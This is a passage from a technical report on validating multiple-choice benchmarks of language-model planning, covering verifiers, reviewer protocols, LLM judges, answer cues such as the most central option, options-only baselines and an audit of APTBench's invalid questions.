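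A verifier for the setup example should run the evaluation itself, or a short version of it. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this for 51 published research projects. Its verifier first looks for common problems such as crashes and missing packages, then runs a small version of an experiment from the project's paper and checks the output. Of 181 failed attempts by agents, 99 passed the first check and failed only the second. Question makers who used only the first check would have to treat those 99 setups as working.

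In one project, a method for adapting language models, the agent tested the project's own library on a toy model, and the library worked. But the paper's experiment also needed a package the agent had never installed. The verifier detected this by running the real training script with 64 examples for three steps, which takes only minutes.

A verifier can also be too strict, because a project may have bugs that no setup plan can fix. Zhou and colleagues call an environment valid if it is reproducible and none of the project's tests or documented commands fail because of the setup. Failures caused by the project's own code don't count. Without this distinction, a verifier could reject a correct plan because of a test that was already broken when the project was published.

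### Repeated runs and a changing internet

A single run isn't enough for a plan that downloads files, because a brief network fault can make a correct plan fail. If this happens with probability *f*, and the test makers accept a plan as a distractor only after it fails *n* separate runs, the chance of accepting a correct plan by mistake is *f*ⁿ. With *f* = 5%, three runs reduce the chance from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,000. The runs should be spread over time, because three runs during the same network outage are little better than one.

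A plan that reaches the time limit might only be slow, so it shouldn't become a distractor unless the question includes a time limit. *HerAgent* (2026), a system for automatic setup, allows 1,800 seconds for each command or build, while Zhou and colleagues allow 3,600 seconds for a whole run.

Repeating the runs doesn't help if the packages have changed. HerAgent's tests fix the versions of the repository and the container's base image, and Kuang and colleagues also fix repository versions. But an installation command may still download whatever version of a package is newest that day, so the key and a distractor could get different packages even from identical commands. The problem is worse for older projects. In DeployBench, five of the ten older projects needed repairs to work with modern software, compared with three of the 41 newer ones.

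The makers could give every option the same packages by saving copies of all the downloads and having each container fetch them from a local server. The copies have to stay outside the container until a step in the plan fetches them, because A-B-C-E would work if the weights were already inside.

Some plans also start programs that keep running in the background, such as a database. Yu and colleagues save copies of containers to avoid repeating the early steps of a trajectory, which cut the time for those steps by 96% in a trial on ten trajectories. They found that a saved copy preserves a container's files but not its running programs, so they replay the steps when a trajectory leaves a background program running.

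### Plans that partly work

Some plans install everything but can't run the evaluation, and some run it but produce a poor result. For example, if the evaluation script fills in missing weights with random numbers, plan A-B-C-E finishes without an error and reports a meaningless score. A verifier that only checks whether the program finished would accept this plan, so the verifier also needs to compare the result with the expected one, allowing for normal variation.

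Other plans are harder to classify. *EnvAgent* (2026), another study of automatic setup, checks separately whether the necessary files are present, whether the packages are installed and compatible, and whether selected commands work. Zhou and colleagues use four grades, from "full" to "shallow", for setups that combine several repositories. Grades like these could provide the scale that strict superiority needs. Test makers who use exclusive validity should leave out any plan close to the cut-off. For example, a plan that runs nine of a project's ten documented commands is a poor distractor if most users would never need the tenth.

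### The cost of checking

The computing cost seems manageable. Agents in DeployBench averaged 6 to 19 minutes per task, depending on the model, including the time they spent deciding what to do. If each of APTBench's 437 setup questions had four options, and each option needed three 15-minute runs, the total would be about 1,300 hours of machine time. Fifty machines could finish in a little over a day, although many research projects need graphics processors, which cost more. Running fixed scripts also doesn't require a language model.

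Writing the verifiers would take more work. Wang and colleagues wrote a setup script and a project-specific check by hand for each of 51 projects, and confirmed that every script passed its check on a fresh machine. They give this manual work as the reason their benchmark is small. APTBench's setup questions would need the same work for more than eight times as many projects before anyone could test a distractor.

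## What can reviewers check when no option can be run?

Some plans have no automatic verifier. No program can run the structure of a report, and a web search may return different pages a month later. A tester could cook one recipe, but could not try the thousands of everyday procedures in STEPBENCH. Questions about such plans need reviewers, either people or language models, to read and judge the options.

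### Why checking the key isn't enough

In the simplest review, a reviewer checks only whether the key is correct. Under exclusive validity, this establishes that *V*(*k*) = 1 but does not check that *V*(*d*) = 0 for any distractor. If a question about the setup example has A-B-C-D-E as its key and A-B-D-C-E as a distractor, a reviewer can correctly confirm the key, but the question is still invalid because the distractor is also a valid plan.

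Having reviewers answer the question without seeing the key works better, but it also misses many second right answers. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020) did this in *QASC* for school-level science questions written by online workers. They had five other workers answer each question and dropped any that at least two of the five got wrong or considered unanswerable.

Suppose a question has two right options that look equally good, so each worker picks the key half the time. The question passes if at most one of the five workers picks the other option, which happens 19% of the time (6/32). If the key looks somewhat better and each worker picks it 80% of the time, the question passes 74% of the time. Some of those workers may have noticed that the other option was just as good, but they could give only one answer.

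### Asking for every acceptable option

A stronger protocol goes like this:

1. Give each reviewer the goal, the starting situation and the options in random order, without revealing the key.
2. Ask the reviewer to mark every acceptable option, and explain that there may be one, several or none.
3. For each rejected option, ask for the specific reason it fails.
4. Have the reviewers work alone, then compare their answers and settle any disagreements.

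Reviewers should have more information than the model taking the test. For a setup plan, they need the README and preferably the code, because a short description of a step often leaves out what the step depends on.

Having to give a reason stops reviewers from rejecting a plan just because it looks unusual. A good reason identifies either the first step that can't work and what that step lacks, or the part of the goal that the plan never reaches.

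| Option | A reviewer's reason for rejecting it | Is the reason good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A-C-B-D-E | C has no environment to install the packages into | Yes |
| A-B-C-E | E has no weights | Only if the evaluation script doesn't download them itself |
| A-B-D-C-E | People usually install the packages before downloading the weights | No, because every step still works |

Reasons also help settle disagreements. Suppose two reviewers reject A-B-C-E, and a third accepts it after finding a line in the evaluation script that downloads missing weights. A majority vote would keep the option as a distractor, but the other two can read the line and confirm that the third reviewer is right.

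For questions that use strict superiority, reviewers can instead compare the options in pairs on the stated criterion, with ties allowed, and reject the question if the key doesn't win all its comparisons.

### How QASC filtered its distractors

This protocol's central idea, asking for all the right answers, goes back at least to QASC. After the first check, Khot and colleagues expanded each question to about 30 options by adding correct answers from other questions. They used the least similar questions to reduce the risk of adding a second right answer. For example, the distractors for a question about what forms caverns by seeping through rock and dissolving limestone include "Something with a head, thorax, and abdomen".

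Three annotators then marked every valid answer to each question in the development and test sets. Khot and colleagues removed any distractor that at least one annotator accepted. They dropped the question if the annotators accepted more than four distractors or didn't accept the key. This eliminated 20% of the questions, or roughly 450 of 2,300.

The remaining questions had 26 to 27 options on average, compared with 30 in the training set, which didn't go through this check. The annotators had therefore accepted three or four distractors per question, even though these mostly came from unrelated questions. Some of those votes were probably mistakes. But a perturbed plan starts as a correct answer to the same question, so it seems more likely to be a second right answer than a distractor from an unrelated question.

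### How many valid distractors slip through?

Removing a distractor when even one reviewer judges it to be a valid plan loses some good distractors, but it catches far more bad ones than requiring a majority vote. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing that a distractor is valid and a 5% chance of mistaking a broken plan for a valid one. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a valid distractor with probability 0.4³ = 0.064.

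| Rule | Valid distractors that slip through | Good distractors lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove after one vote | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Remove after two votes | 35.2% | 0.7% |

Losing 14% of the good distractors hardly matters if the makers have plenty of spares, as Khot and colleagues did. It matters more when a question has only three distractors and each took an hour to write. A single vote could then lead to a closer look at the option instead of automatic removal.

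The figure of 6.4% is probably too optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. They may all read the same incomplete README, or all assume that installation has to come before downloading. Suppose nobody can spot 20% of the valid distractors from the available material, and each reviewer spots 75% of the others. Each still notices 60% overall, but the share that all three miss is now

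0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 0.2125

or about 21%, more than three times as high. Adding reviewers barely helps, because even a hundred of them would miss the same 20%. It would help more to choose reviewers with different knowledge, such as one who has used the project and one who has read its code.

### What the human checks of plans covered

The human checks in STEPBENCH covered the reference plans but not the distractors. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 200 plans that a language model had cleaned up. They compared the original and edited steps side by side and judged whether the model had kept the necessary steps, put them in a logical order and removed the rest. A majority of the annotators accepted 81.5% of the plans, and pairs of annotators agreed on 84.5% to 89.5%.

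Rahmani and colleagues sampled these plans from the finished benchmark. If the same rate holds throughout, about 1,270 of its 6,885 plans have a doubtful edit. Some of these edits may not spoil a question. For example, an unnecessary step left in a recipe may not affect which of four options fills a gap elsewhere. But even a perfect score on this check wouldn't show that a borrowed step is wrong in its new place.

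Qin and colleagues write that APTBench's questions "undergo human validation to ensure their accuracy". In their main description of how they built the benchmark, they don't report how many people checked each question, whether the checkers saw the answer key, how often they agreed or how many questions were rejected.

The published counts suggest the reviewers rejected few questions. The 147 GitHub threads that passed the filters became 147 repair questions, and the 300 sampled research plans became 298 questions about report structure. The 489 repositories became 437 setup questions, a loss of 11% for all reasons combined. The reviewers may have corrected some questions instead of rejecting them. But given QASC's loss of 20%, and the many invalid questions that a later automated audit found in APTBench, they probably concentrated on the answer keys.

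### Is the distractor the same as the key?

Language models can review far more options than people can, but the result depends heavily on what they are prompted to check. The narrowest check is whether a distractor means the same as the key. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this check in Iterative Distractor Curation, a method for making harder distractors for medical questions. The questions are for training models by reinforcement learning, so if a distractor were also correct, a model would be penalised for choosing it.

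Guo and colleagues give a language model the question, the key and a new distractor, and use it to check whether the two answers are equivalent. Over 35,000 rounds of generation for 5,000 questions, it flagged 652 distractors as equivalent to the key, in pairs such as "vitamin B1" and "thiamine". These came from only 222 questions, nearly three per question, so a replacement needs checking as carefully as the original. They don't report how often people agreed with the check.

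This check could catch APTBench's duplicate options, such as the two that both propose running the script again. But it would miss A-B-D-C-E, which differs in meaning from the key even though both plans work. Under the prompt, any difference in meaning, specificity, certainty or scope makes two answers "not equivalent", so a more detailed version of the key could also pass as a distractor.

These gaps are more serious because the method also replaces the weakest distractor whenever a model chooses the new one more often, and a second right answer should attract many choices. Khot and colleagues also selected distractors that fooled models, but in the development and test sets they first removed those that annotators considered valid. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, trained a model to write distractors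 that students are likely to choose. They acknowledge that it sometimes writes invalid ones, which experts or a strong language model have to catch.

Lee and colleagues also found that when a question asks for an incorrect statement, models tend to write false distractors. The distractors should be true, so each false one is another right answer. The same could happen when a question asks which plan will fail, since every distractor has to be a plan that works.

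### Is the distractor wrong?

A more useful check is whether the distractor is wrong. *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) included this check in a cycle of writing and checking questions. Each question has two options, and GPT-4o writes the wrong one by slightly changing the right one. In one question about a traditional heated floor, the options differ only in whether to keep the fire burning strongly or steadily.

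GPT-5 then checks that the distractor is wrong, that it doesn't contradict itself, and that a clear physical principle separates it from the key. A distractor that is merely ambiguous fails the first check. If the distractor fails any check, GPT-4o writes another, up to three attempts.

The prompt labels one option as correct and the other as incorrect, which may encourage GPT-5 to justify the labels. A person reviewed the 317 questions that remained after this and other filters, and accepted only 181, or 57%. Some questions were rejected for unclear wording or cultural mistakes, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how many distractors were valid. With only one reviewer, agreement couldn't be measured. Still, human review was needed even after a strong model had checked the questions.

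### StepEval and critical failures

Rahmani and colleagues measured how well a model's judgements match people's. Their system, StepEval, grades plans that models write, but it could also review distractors. The judge model is given the goal, a reference plan and the new plan, and checks for a critical failure, which is an error that prevents the goal from being achieved or makes the instructions unusable. Different wording, harmless extra steps and changes of order that don't affect the outcome are acceptable.

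For example, the reference plan for checking how long a Linux computer has been running uses the command "uptime -p". A plan that leaves out "-p" is acceptable because the command still gives the answer, though in a different format. A plan for blurring the background in a Zoom call fails if it selects a replacement picture instead. By this standard, A-B-D-C-E should be acceptable, so the judge would correctly reject it as a distractor.

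Some of the detailed rules are stricter than the general standard. The judge's prompt lists needless repetition as a critical failure, and one example is a head lice treatment that repeats the shampooing. A setup plan that installs the requirements twice could therefore fail even though it works. The prompt also describes the reference plan as guaranteed to work and discourages the judge from using outside knowledge. A test maker would have to change these rules before using StepEval to certify exclusive validity.

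Three people labelled 200 plans by the same standard. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.61. GPT-5 matched their majority label on 85.5% of the plans, and a much smaller model, trained on GPT-5's judgements to reduce costs, matched it on 82.5%. When two of the annotators agreed on a plan, the third agreed with them 87.2% to 90.5% of the time, depending on which annotator was the third.

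The most dangerous mistake for a test maker is to call a working plan a failure, because that plan can then become a distractor. The published percentages imply that people found no critical failure in 99 of the plans, and that GPT-5 marked 16 of those 99 plans as failures.

Suppose 20% of a question maker's candidate distractors are valid plans. Without a check, a question with three distractors has a 49% chance of including at least one of them. If the maker keeps only distractors that GPT-5 calls failures, and GPT-5 performs as it did on the 200 plans, the chance falls to about 13%, which is still too high to certify that every distractor is wrong. GPT-5's error rate could also be higher on perturbed plans, which often differ from a correct plan by a single step.

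A second model may catch few of the first model's errors. GPT-5 disagreed with the human majority on 29 of the 200 plans, and the smaller judge on 35. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about five plans. But the two judges gave the same verdict on 92% of the plans, so both were wrong on 24. This is an extreme case because the smaller judge learned from GPT-5, but other models with similar training could also share errors.

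### Repairing a failed question

Dropping every question that has a second right answer is the simplest response, but it will remove more of the tasks whose steps can go in many orders than of those with a rigid order. The test will then measure less of the planning that requires judgement about which orders matter.

Reviewers can keep a task by replacing its faulty option. In QASC, Khot and colleagues recovered 2,774 of the 3,361 questions that had failed the first check. To be recovered, a question needed at least one worker to have chosen the right answer and no more than two to have called it unanswerable. They then replaced all the original distractors with seven new ones, because any of the originals might have been right. For plans, replacing one option may be enough, but the new option has to go through the same review.

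Third, the makers could state a criterion that separates the key from the other valid option. Asking for the fewest steps rules out a plan with a useless step, but not A-B-D-C-E. They could ask for the plan that installs the packages before downloading the weights, but a model could answer that by reading the options, without planning.

Test makers can also accept several answers. If they give credit for either of two right options out of four, the chance score for that question rises from 25% to 50%, so they have to adjust the baseline. Requiring the model to mark every right option makes a lucky guess much less likely, but it also makes the question harder. Qin and colleagues allow several right answers in APTBench's questions about which statements a web page supports. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best scores on these, 54.3% in English and 25.4% in Chinese, compared with 94.6% and 89.3% for choosing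 the best finished report.

None of these repairs helps if reviewers reject the key. The makers then need a new one that reviewers accept without being told which option is the key. The makers also have to recheck every distractor, because one that was worse than the old key may be as good as the new one.

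## Can the right option be picked without understanding the task?

A question can have exactly one right answer and still be easy to answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a question about the setup example offers these four plans:

- A-B-C-D-E
- A-B-D-E, which never installs the requirements
- A-B-C-E-D, which runs the evaluation before the weights arrive
- A-B-C-X-D-E, where X deletes the environment and the packages in it

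The last three plans all fail, so the question meets the standard of exclusive validity. But somebody who has never used a computer could answer it by comparing the options. Three of the four plans include C, three put D before E, and three have no X. Only A-B-C-D-E matches the majority on all three points.

### Why the original plan stands out

The cue comes from perturbation itself. Count each added step, removed step or swap of neighbouring steps as one edit, and let *d*(*p*, *q*) be the smallest number of edits that turns plan *p* into plan *q*. The distances are:

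| | A-B-C-D-E | A-B-D-E | A-B-C-E-D | A-B-C-X-D-E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D-E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A-B-D-E | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A-B-C-E-D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| A-B-C-X-D-E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The test makers produced each distractor by editing the correct option once, so the correct option is one edit away from every distractor. Turning one distractor into another takes two edits, one to repair a fault and one to introduce a different fault. A program can therefore find the correct option by counting the edits from each option to all the others and picking the one with the lowest total, which we will call the most central option.

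If *n* options are made this way and the edits don't overlap, the key's total is *n* − 1 and each distractor's is 1 + 2(*n* − 2), or 2*n* − 3. With seven options, the totals are 6 and 11. Adding distractors lowers the expected score from random guessing but also makes the key stand out more.

Exam writers call this cue convergence. NBME's current guide illustrates it with a question about where local anesthetics work best. Each of the five options combines a form of the drug (anionic, cationic or uncharged) with a side of the nerve membrane (inside or outside). "Inside" appears three times, "anionic" only once, and three options involve a charged form. From these counts alone, a test-taker can find the key, which is the cationic form acting from inside. According to the guide, the flaw arises when writers start with the correct answer and write the distractors as permutations of it. Perturbing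 a correct plan produces distractors in much the same way.

APTBench's web-search questions can have the same flaw. In the Abkhazia example, two of the possible distractors keep the right subtask, looking up Gunba's education, but one searches for his opponent's education and the other gets the tool's name wrong. Counting the key, three of the six options include that subtask. The correct tool name also appears three times and the correct search terms twice, more often than any alternative. Only the key has the most common subtask, tool and search terms.

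Tests of image captions had a related problem. SugarCrepe, a benchmark from 2023, showed that models could reject rule-generated wrong captions without seeing the image. A rule that swaps two nouns might turn "a man riding a horse" into "a horse riding a man", which sounds wrong whatever the picture shows.

A model won't necessarily use such cues. All six distractors in APTBench's questions about report structure are made from the key, yet Llama 3.2-3B did no better than chance. Qin and colleagues report 56% for the similarly small Qwen3-4B. That score could come from good judgement about reports or from comparing the options, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

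### Combining two faults

Test makers can remove this cue by choosing two faults that don't affect each other. One option has neither fault, one has only the first, one has only the second, and one has both.

| Option | Installation | Last two steps | Total distance to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D-E | Present | Right order | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| A-B-D-E | Missing | Right order | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
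| A-B-C-E-D | Present | Wrong order | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| A-B-E-D | Missing | Wrong order | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

Every total is 4, so no option is more central than another. Two options include the installation and two don't, and the last two steps are likewise split evenly. This follows NBME's advice to balance the use of terms across the options. With *k* faults, the same design gives 2ᵏ options, each with a total of *k* × 2ᵏ⁻¹, so three faults give eight options with a total of 12 each.

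Two changes to a plan can cancel each other out, so the test makers also have to check that the plan with both faults fails. A-B-E-D fails because the evaluation has neither packages nor weights. A short plan may not have two separate places where a change would make it fail.

The design also makes guessing easier for a model with partial knowledge. A model that notices only the missing installation can reject both A-B-D-E and A-B-E-D, which leaves a 50% chance of guessing right. Suppose a model spots one fault with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, independently, and guesses among the options it hasn't rejected. Its expected score is

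(1 + *p*)(1 + *q*) / 4

A model that spots each fault half the time scores 56% on the two-fault question. With three distractors that each have a different fault, the same model would score 47% if it ignored the central-option cue. The two-fault question also covers only two kinds of mistake instead of three.

Length can still help, because the key is one of the two longest options whenever one of the faults is an omission. Test makers can avoid this by using two swaps as the faults, as in A-B-C-D-E (the key), A-C-B-D-E, A-B-C-E-D and A-C-B-E-D. All four plans have five steps and a total distance of 4, and only the key works. But a test made entirely of such questions would measure only whether models know the right order.

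Another approach is to put a distractor in the centre. If the options are A-B-C-E-D and three plans one edit away from it (A-B-C-D-E, A-C-B-E-D and A-B-E-C-D), the most central option is A-B-C-E-D, which fails. If the key is central in only a quarter of a test's four-option questions, choosing the most central option scores no better than chance. But A-C-B-E-D and A-B-E-C-D each break two dependencies, so they may be too easy to reject.

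Adding "none of the above" does not always stop a test-taker from working out the answer by comparing the options. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of the skills a robot needs, uses such options to make models consider every choice. Suppose "none of the above" replaced A-B-C-D-E in the first question in this section. Of the three remaining plans, two include C, two put D before E, and two have no X. A test-taker could reconstruct A-B-C-D-E from these majorities, notice that it is missing, and choose "none of the above".

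That option also suits only questions with exclusive validity. NBME warns against it when options aren't absolutely true or false, because a knowledgeable candidate may think of a better answer than the keyed one. Questions about the best structure for a report would have the same problem.

### Length and wording

NCCPA (2021), which certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns exam writers that the correct answer is often longer and more detailed than the others. Examinees can then choose it without reading the question. Wrong options made by altering a correct plan give a different length cue, because removing steps shortens a plan and adding steps lengthens it.

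If a setup question in APTBench had two distractors with reordered steps, two with omitted steps and two with added steps, the correct plan and the two reordered plans would usually be the middle three in length. Picking one of these three at random would score 33%, compared with 14% for guessing among all seven options.

Balancing the whole set removes such cues. In the DeepSWE questions from Yu and colleagues, the correct option is the longest, second-longest, third-longest and shortest 189 times each, so always picking the same length rank scores no better than chance.

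Wording is harder to balance, because a harmful added step, such as a deletion, looks suspicious even to a reader who can't work out what it would break. One remedy is to include the alarming step in every option and change only its position. For example, if step X deletes an environment, A-X-B-C-D-E clears away any old environment before creating a new one, while A-B-C-X-D-E deletes the new one. Both plans contain the same steps, so the reader has to work out what X does in each.

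Step numbers can also reveal that a plan was altered. Renumbering the steps, as APTBench's prompt requires, doesn't correct references inside them. If a step reads "activate the environment from step 2" but the environment is now created in step 4, a test-taker can tell that the steps were reordered.

Some distractors even include a description of their own error. Qin and colleagues forbid this in the web-search prompts and suggest neutral phrases such as "continue adjusting search terms". But if such a phrase appears mostly in distractors, it becomes a new cue that a model could learn from the solved examples at the start of each test prompt. The setup prompt has no such ban, and each flawed plan comes with a title and explanation of the error that the test makers have to remove.

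Style can give the answer away when the key and the distractors have different writers. In APTBench's bug-fixing questions, a person wrote the key and language models wrote the distractors. In Patch MCQ, three models wrote the keys and other models wrote the distractors. A test-taker that recognised the writing habits of those three could gain an advantage. Using the same models for both would remove this cue.

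Yu and colleagues scored each option separately and chose the one to which a base model assigned the highest probability per byte. Accuracy averaged 27% on the DeepSWE questions, close to chance, so natural-sounding text was little help there. It averaged 37% on the SWE-bench Verified questions. Wording could explain the higher score, but the models were also given the trajectory, so the score might reflect real knowledge or memorization of the tasks.

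### Position

Some models favour a particular answer letter, whatever option it labels. If the correct answer were often in the same position, this preference could raise or lower a model's score. Qi and colleagues balance the position of the correct answer across the test, so always answering A scores no better than random guessing. But a preference for A can still change a model's answers to individual questions.

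Yu and colleagues deal with this by rotation. They ask each four-option question four times and move the options along one place each time, so that every option appears once beside every letter. If *p*ᵣ(*o*) is the probability of the letter beside option *o* in rotation *r*, the option's final score is

*p̄*(*o*) = [*p*₀(*o*) + *p*₁(*o*) + *p*₂(*o*) + *p*₃(*o*)] / 4

and the option with the highest score is the model's answer. If a preference for A adds the same amount to whatever option is beside it, every option gets that bonus once, and the bonuses cancel. For this reason, Yu and colleagues score a question only if they can read an answer in all four rotations.

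Rotation raised the average accuracy of ten base models on the DeepSWE questions from 37.2% to 41.1%. Changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 8.1, which altered the ranking. With a single order, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.6% and Hy3-Preview scored 42.7%, but with all four orders Hy3-Preview was ahead, at 50.8% to 50.3%. Rotation takes four times as many requests and does not remove cues in the options themselves.

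### Answering from the options alone

The most direct way to look for cues in the options is to hide the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. When a test had no separate training questions, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

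| Test | Subject | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | Everyday situations to complete | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |

These tests show how much the options can reveal, though none of them is about plans. On MMMU-Pro, the model saw neither the question nor the image.

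MMLU-Pro shows that more options don't necessarily help. Its makers had a language model write extra distractors, which raised the number of options from four to ten. Chance fell from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Guo and colleagues have a formula that helps explain this. They write the probability of choosing the key after faulty reasoning as

(1 − *λ*)*s* + *λ*/*n*

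where *n* is the number of options, *λ* is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is how strongly the model prefers the key despite its faulty reasoning. More options shrink only the guessing term, *λ*/*n*. If the new distractors are weak or share a recognisable style, *s* can stay high or even rise.

GoldenSwag shows how hard the cues are to remove. It is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short scene. Prompted models that see only the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but Chandak and colleagues' trained model did better, scoring 93% compared with 87%. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an automated audit of multiple-choice tests, found that the clean-up had reduced the share of questions with noticeable differences in option length from 52% to 43%, while the share with grammatical mismatches between the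 question and the options rose from 68% to 79%.

Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without training it for the task. The trained score of 41% therefore measures how much information the options contain, not how much an ordinary model uses. It is a lower limit, because a better classifier might find more.

### Is it cheating?

Chandak and colleagues treat picking the right option without seeing the question as a shortcut, because the model can't be answering the question. They recommend dropping the options, having models write their own answers, and using another model to compare these with a reference answer. This works well for questions with one short answer, but less well for plans, because a good plan can differ from the reference.

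Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that much of models' success at choosing the right option without seeing the question is legitimate. They gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three tests, and all the models beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. They also read 180 explanations that three models wrote for their ARC answers. In these, the models sometimes relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been.

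When models tried to infer the missing question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they chose the right answer, but only 9% of the time if they chose the wrong one. Inferring a question from its answers takes knowledge of the subject and some ingenuity. But Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, and a model's written explanation may not reflect how it chose.

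*BenchMarker* uses this distinction to define a shortcut more narrowly. Three strong models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess matches the original. A correct answer counts as a shortcut only if the guess doesn't match. On TruthfulQA, this cut the share of suspicious questions from 83% to 6%. Across 12 tests, removing the remaining shortcut questions left the ranking of ten models unchanged. The judge agreed with people on 82% of a sample, so individual labels are only approximate.

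Both sides are partly right about planning questions, depending on the cue. A model that knows an evaluation needs model weights can reject A-B-C-E-D without seeing the repository, which takes real knowledge about planning. But APTBench includes the repository's folders and import statements to test whether a model can use them. If a model does just as well without them, the question measures general familiarity with software projects, which is useful but not what the question was meant to test.

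The central-option cue is a clearer fault. A program can use it even after replacing every step with a meaningless label, so choosing the right option this way shows no knowledge of the task. The unchanged rankings in *BenchMarker* are weak evidence that this cue is harmless, because those tests had shortcuts in only some of their questions, while perturbation can put this cue in nearly every question.

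Changing the scoring wouldn't solve the problem. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) describes rules from human exams that discourage guessing, such as subtracting points for wrong answers and letting candidates abstain. But a model that finds the correct answer by comparing the options isn't guessing, so it would still get full marks.

Rewriting the options can stop a model from picking the correct one without seeing the question. In one ARC question, the task is to choose which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct option, the car engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. In a planning question,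 the correct option could stand out in the same way if it were the only one to use a certain tool.

### Baselines to publish

A new test of planning should publish at least three baselines alongside the chance score:

- **Options only.** The makers remove the goal, the starting situation and any trajectory, then have the tested models choose from what is left. They should also train a small model on part of the test and score it on the rest, keeping all questions from one project on the same side of the split.
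- **Most central option.** A program picks the option with the lowest total distance to the others. Tied options share the credit, so a four-way tie counts as 25%.
- **Longest option.** A program picks the longest option, with the same rule for ties. Perturbed plans can make the key the shortest or middle option, so the makers should also publish the scores for the other length ranks.

For planning questions, another version of the test could keep the goal but remove the repository or trajectory. Comparing the score on this version with the options-only score would show how much the goal helps, and comparing it with the full score would show how much the models gain from the evidence they are supposed to use.

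The two program baselines cost almost nothing, and they can expose a fault before anyone runs a model. Here are their scores on three of this section's questions, with length measured in steps:

| Distractors | Most central option | Longest option |
|---|---|---|
| An omission, a swap and an insertion | 100% | 0% |
| An omission, a swap, and both together | 25% | 50% |
| Two different swaps, and both together | 25% | 25% |

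The longest-option baseline alone would have made the first set look safe, because its longest plan is the one with the harmful extra step.

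## How often do published questions fail, and do their scores still predict agent performance?

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of APTBench's software questions and classified 727, or 43.2%, as invalid. They also found that base models' scores on APTBench closely tracked how well their post-trained versions performed as agents. Both findings can be true because a test can rank models correctly without accurately measuring what each one can do.

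### What the audit found

Yu and colleagues developed a rubric with the help of an AI agent and applied it by automated review. The rubric required exclusive validity, meaning that the key answers the question correctly and no other option does. The review included running code and inspecting the repository where necessary.

| Part of APTBench | Source of the distractors | Questions | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
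| Fixing a bug | Patches that failed the tests | 232 | 63 (27.2%) |
| Next step in fixing a bug | Later steps in the same trajectory | 243 | 81 (33.3%) |
| Writing a test | Tests that failed to reproduce the bug | 1,060 | 450 (42.5%) |
| Repairing a failed setup | Perturbations of the key | 147 | 133 (90.5%) |

This report has already discussed both published examples. One question has two identical options. The other is about a dataset, and the answer marked correct is to reinstall a package.

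The overall failure rate is a poor guide to how often questions built from altered plans fail, because 63% of the audited questions are about writing tests. Nearly all the repair questions failed, and they are the only ones whose wrong options were made by altering steps in a correct plan.

Yu and colleagues didn't audit the 437 setup-plan questions, so it isn't clear how far this result extends to them. Qin and colleagues made the distractors in both parts the same way, so harmless reorderings could appear in either. The setup questions probably have fewer wrong keys, because their keys come from the project's own README. A repair key comes from the most upvoted reply in a GitHub thread, which may have solved a different user's problem.

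The audit also left out the deep-research questions and the 283 questions about locating a bug. For the bug questions, Qin and colleagues made the distractors harder by choosing pieces of code that overlap with the faulty piece. A distractor may therefore contain part or all of the bug.

### How reliable is the audit?

Yu and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the automated review, how many questions had a wrong key, or how many had a second right answer. They also have a competing test, Patch MCQ, and didn't publish a similar audit of its questions.

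A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the review catches every invalid question but also wrongly flags a share *f* of the valid ones. If the true share of invalid questions is *t*, the review flags

*t* + *f*(1 − *t*)

If *f* is the same in all four parts, it can be at most 27.2%, the share of bug-fixing questions that were flagged. At that value, only 22% of all the audited questions would be invalid, but 87% of the repair questions would be. The overall flagged share could therefore be nearly twice the true invalid share, while the figure for repair questions would barely change.

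The weak point is the assumption that *f* is the same everywhere. A reviewer can often settle a question about a bug fix by running the project's tests. An old GitHub thread about a broken installation usually has no such test, so reviewers may have made more mistakes on questions about such threads.

In the same month, eight of APTBench's nine authors published a different way to test base models. In that paper, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin and colleagues describe APTBench as a static test that gives little insight into how a model interacts with its environment. They don't mention the audit, which may have come out too late for them to respond.

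### A score above the ceiling

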